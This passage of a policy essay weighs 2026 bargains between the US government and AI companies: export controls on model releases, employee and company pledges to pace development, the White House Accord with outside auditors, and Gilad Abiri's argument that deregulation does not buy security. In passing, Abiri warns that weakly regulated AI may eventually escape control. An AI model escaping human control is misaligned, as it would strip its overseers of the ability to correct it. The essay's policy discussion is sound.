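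A company that puts a model on the open internet can't easily keep foreigners from using it, so an export rule can also determine which models Americans may use.

The company gives up control over its release date and sometimes its market, and gets permission to sell. The government gets a say over each model and can enforce its decisions by law, which makes the arrangement much stronger than a voluntary promise to test. But the company cannot hold the government to anything. Officials have not published the standards that a model must meet, and they could refuse a model for foreign-policy reasons that have little to do with safety. A system built to keep models away from China could also approve a model that was dangerous in other ways. And because the system covers only releases, a developer could still build and use a risky model inside the company.

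The bargain also has a disadvantage abroad. MacCarthy writes that foreign governments have discovered that Washington has a "kill switch" for American models, which makes it harder to persuade them to give up Chinese ones. China is moving towards a similar system, and each government may end up banning the other's models. An American ban would hurt American companies, which use Chinese models widely. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models.

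MacCarthy would replace secret decisions with published standards. A neutral technical body would set the standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, before release. The government could enforce this by forbidding cloud providers and websites to host any foreign open model that had not passed. Companies would then know, as they do not now, what they had to do to get permission. This would be a fairer exchange than the present system, but it would work only if officials gave up some of the discretion they have just acquired.

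### Developers offer to slow down

In 2026, employees of the AI companies also made voluntary offers. Employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They cannot commit their employers, but they have some influence because, as Zelikow and colleagues note, top talent is scarce and companies outbid one another for it. Employees of OpenAI and Google had already filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic in the Washington case.

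On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it moved, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

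The pledge on evaluators gives outsiders a person inside the company who could see models before release, which they have lacked. The companies got mostly goodwill, and perhaps a better position if Congress later passed a law. Only the companies could enforce the pledges. If a developer can dismiss its evaluators or keep their findings private, the evaluators will be least useful when they find something serious.

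The second step is harder for the companies to take by themselves. Competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and none of them wants to slow down alone. The government could solve both problems by permitting a narrow agreement on safety or by imposing the same pace on everyone. This would fit naturally into a grand bargain, because the government can offer legal permission without giving up any chips or power. Buchanan and Collins do not include it, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

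A sceptic could add that a leading company gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead. That suspicion is fair, and one can test it by looking at what the company gives up. Opening its offices to evaluators burdens Anthropic whatever its rivals do, whereas coordination would restrain them too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit, an Indian business channel, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court let the government keep calling it a supply chain risk.

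The Associated Press describes the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to monitor safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Companies that already had safety teams gave up little by signing. The reported terms do not oblige the government to provide electricity, visas or protection from spies, or to leave the companies alone. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary accord would make a law less likely, and the president could say he had dealt with the issue without regulating.

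The outside auditor is potentially the most valuable part of the bargain. Zelikow and colleagues write that companies should not grade their own homework, and an auditor could prevent that. But the auditor will find it difficult to stop a release if the company chooses and pays it and nobody has agreed what counts as a dangerous result. An overseer without legal powers could do little more than publish a critical report.

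Securities law may provide some enforcement. A company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, so Anthropic would now take a legal risk if it falsely claimed to follow the accord. But such lawsuits would punish false statements rather than breaches of the accord, and a company could avoid them by saying less.

### Does deregulation buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who later wrote the Caixin article on the US-China talks, argues against the belief behind arrangements like this one, that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules so its companies can win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice".

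Abiri thinks this fails even on its own terms. He argues that a lead in AI does not last, because capabilities spread quickly, and cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that gave up its rules for such a lead would soon lose the lead and still be without the rules. He also denies that deregulation reliably speeds up innovation, since clear rules can attract investment and clarify what companies may be liable for. He thinks deregulation makes a country less secure, because weakly regulated AI can help foreign propagandists, then people who want biological weapons, and may eventually escape control.

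Even a short lead can matter, though. If a model finds serious software flaws six months before a rival's model does, defenders have six months to repair them. The larger American lead in computing power may also last longer. These points weaken Abiri's first argument, but they don't show that safety tests would use up the lead, since a two-week test would take only a small part of six months.

Another reply is that some rules slow companies down for little benefit. Zelikow and colleagues complain that environmental reviews have added years to the construction of American infrastructure. One can accept Abiri's argument without defending those delays. Washington could approve power lines faster and still insist on testing models, since the two sets of rules are largely unrelated. Buchanan and Collins make a similar point with nineteenth-century railways, where government rules on brakes and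 couplings made trains both faster and safer. Their bargain would withstand Abiri's criticism if the government made testing a condition of its help.

The strongest reply to Abiri is that American rules do not bind anyone in China, and a bioweapon designed with a foreign model would be just as deadly. His own evidence that capabilities spread strengthens this reply. He reasonably concludes that governments have to cooperate, but a president who doubts that China will cooperate could agree with him about the shared danger and still prefer to be ahead when it arrives. Even so, that president would have a reason to regulate the models that American companies release, since foreign attackers can use those too.

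### Who is missing from the room

Most of these arrangements had very few participants. Amodei and Michael traded drafts by email about what the military could do with AI, officials decided on model releases in private, and a president and six companies signed the accord. Buchanan and Collins want civil society to help weigh the risks, and Zelikow and colleagues say that evaluators should measure the dangers and leave democratic government to weigh them against the benefits. In practice, the public learned many details of the Anthropic dispute because one side sued. Outsiders could not file briefs about the accord, but the appeals court in the Anthropic case received 15 from outside groups and individuals, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians.

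Secrecy will probably increase if the bargain works as its supporters hope. A company that uses classified data to test its models, or helps plan military operations, can tell the public less about what those models do. The company may also become harder to replace. Zelikow and colleagues think frontier AI may be a natural oligopoly because only a handful of firms can afford it, and if the government gives those firms electricity and chips first, others will find it harder to catch up. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want limits on how a supported company can use its position.

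Congress could settle the narrowest of these disputes by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and setting conditions for autonomous weapons. "All lawful uses" would then no longer include what Anthropic feared. The Pentagon would not have to give a supplier a veto, and the limits would apply whichever supplier it used. A later administration would need a new law to remove the limits, whereas Hegseth could demand in a meeting that Anthropic drop its terms. Enforcement would still be difficult because much of the military's use of AI is secret and judges can rule only on cases that someone brings.
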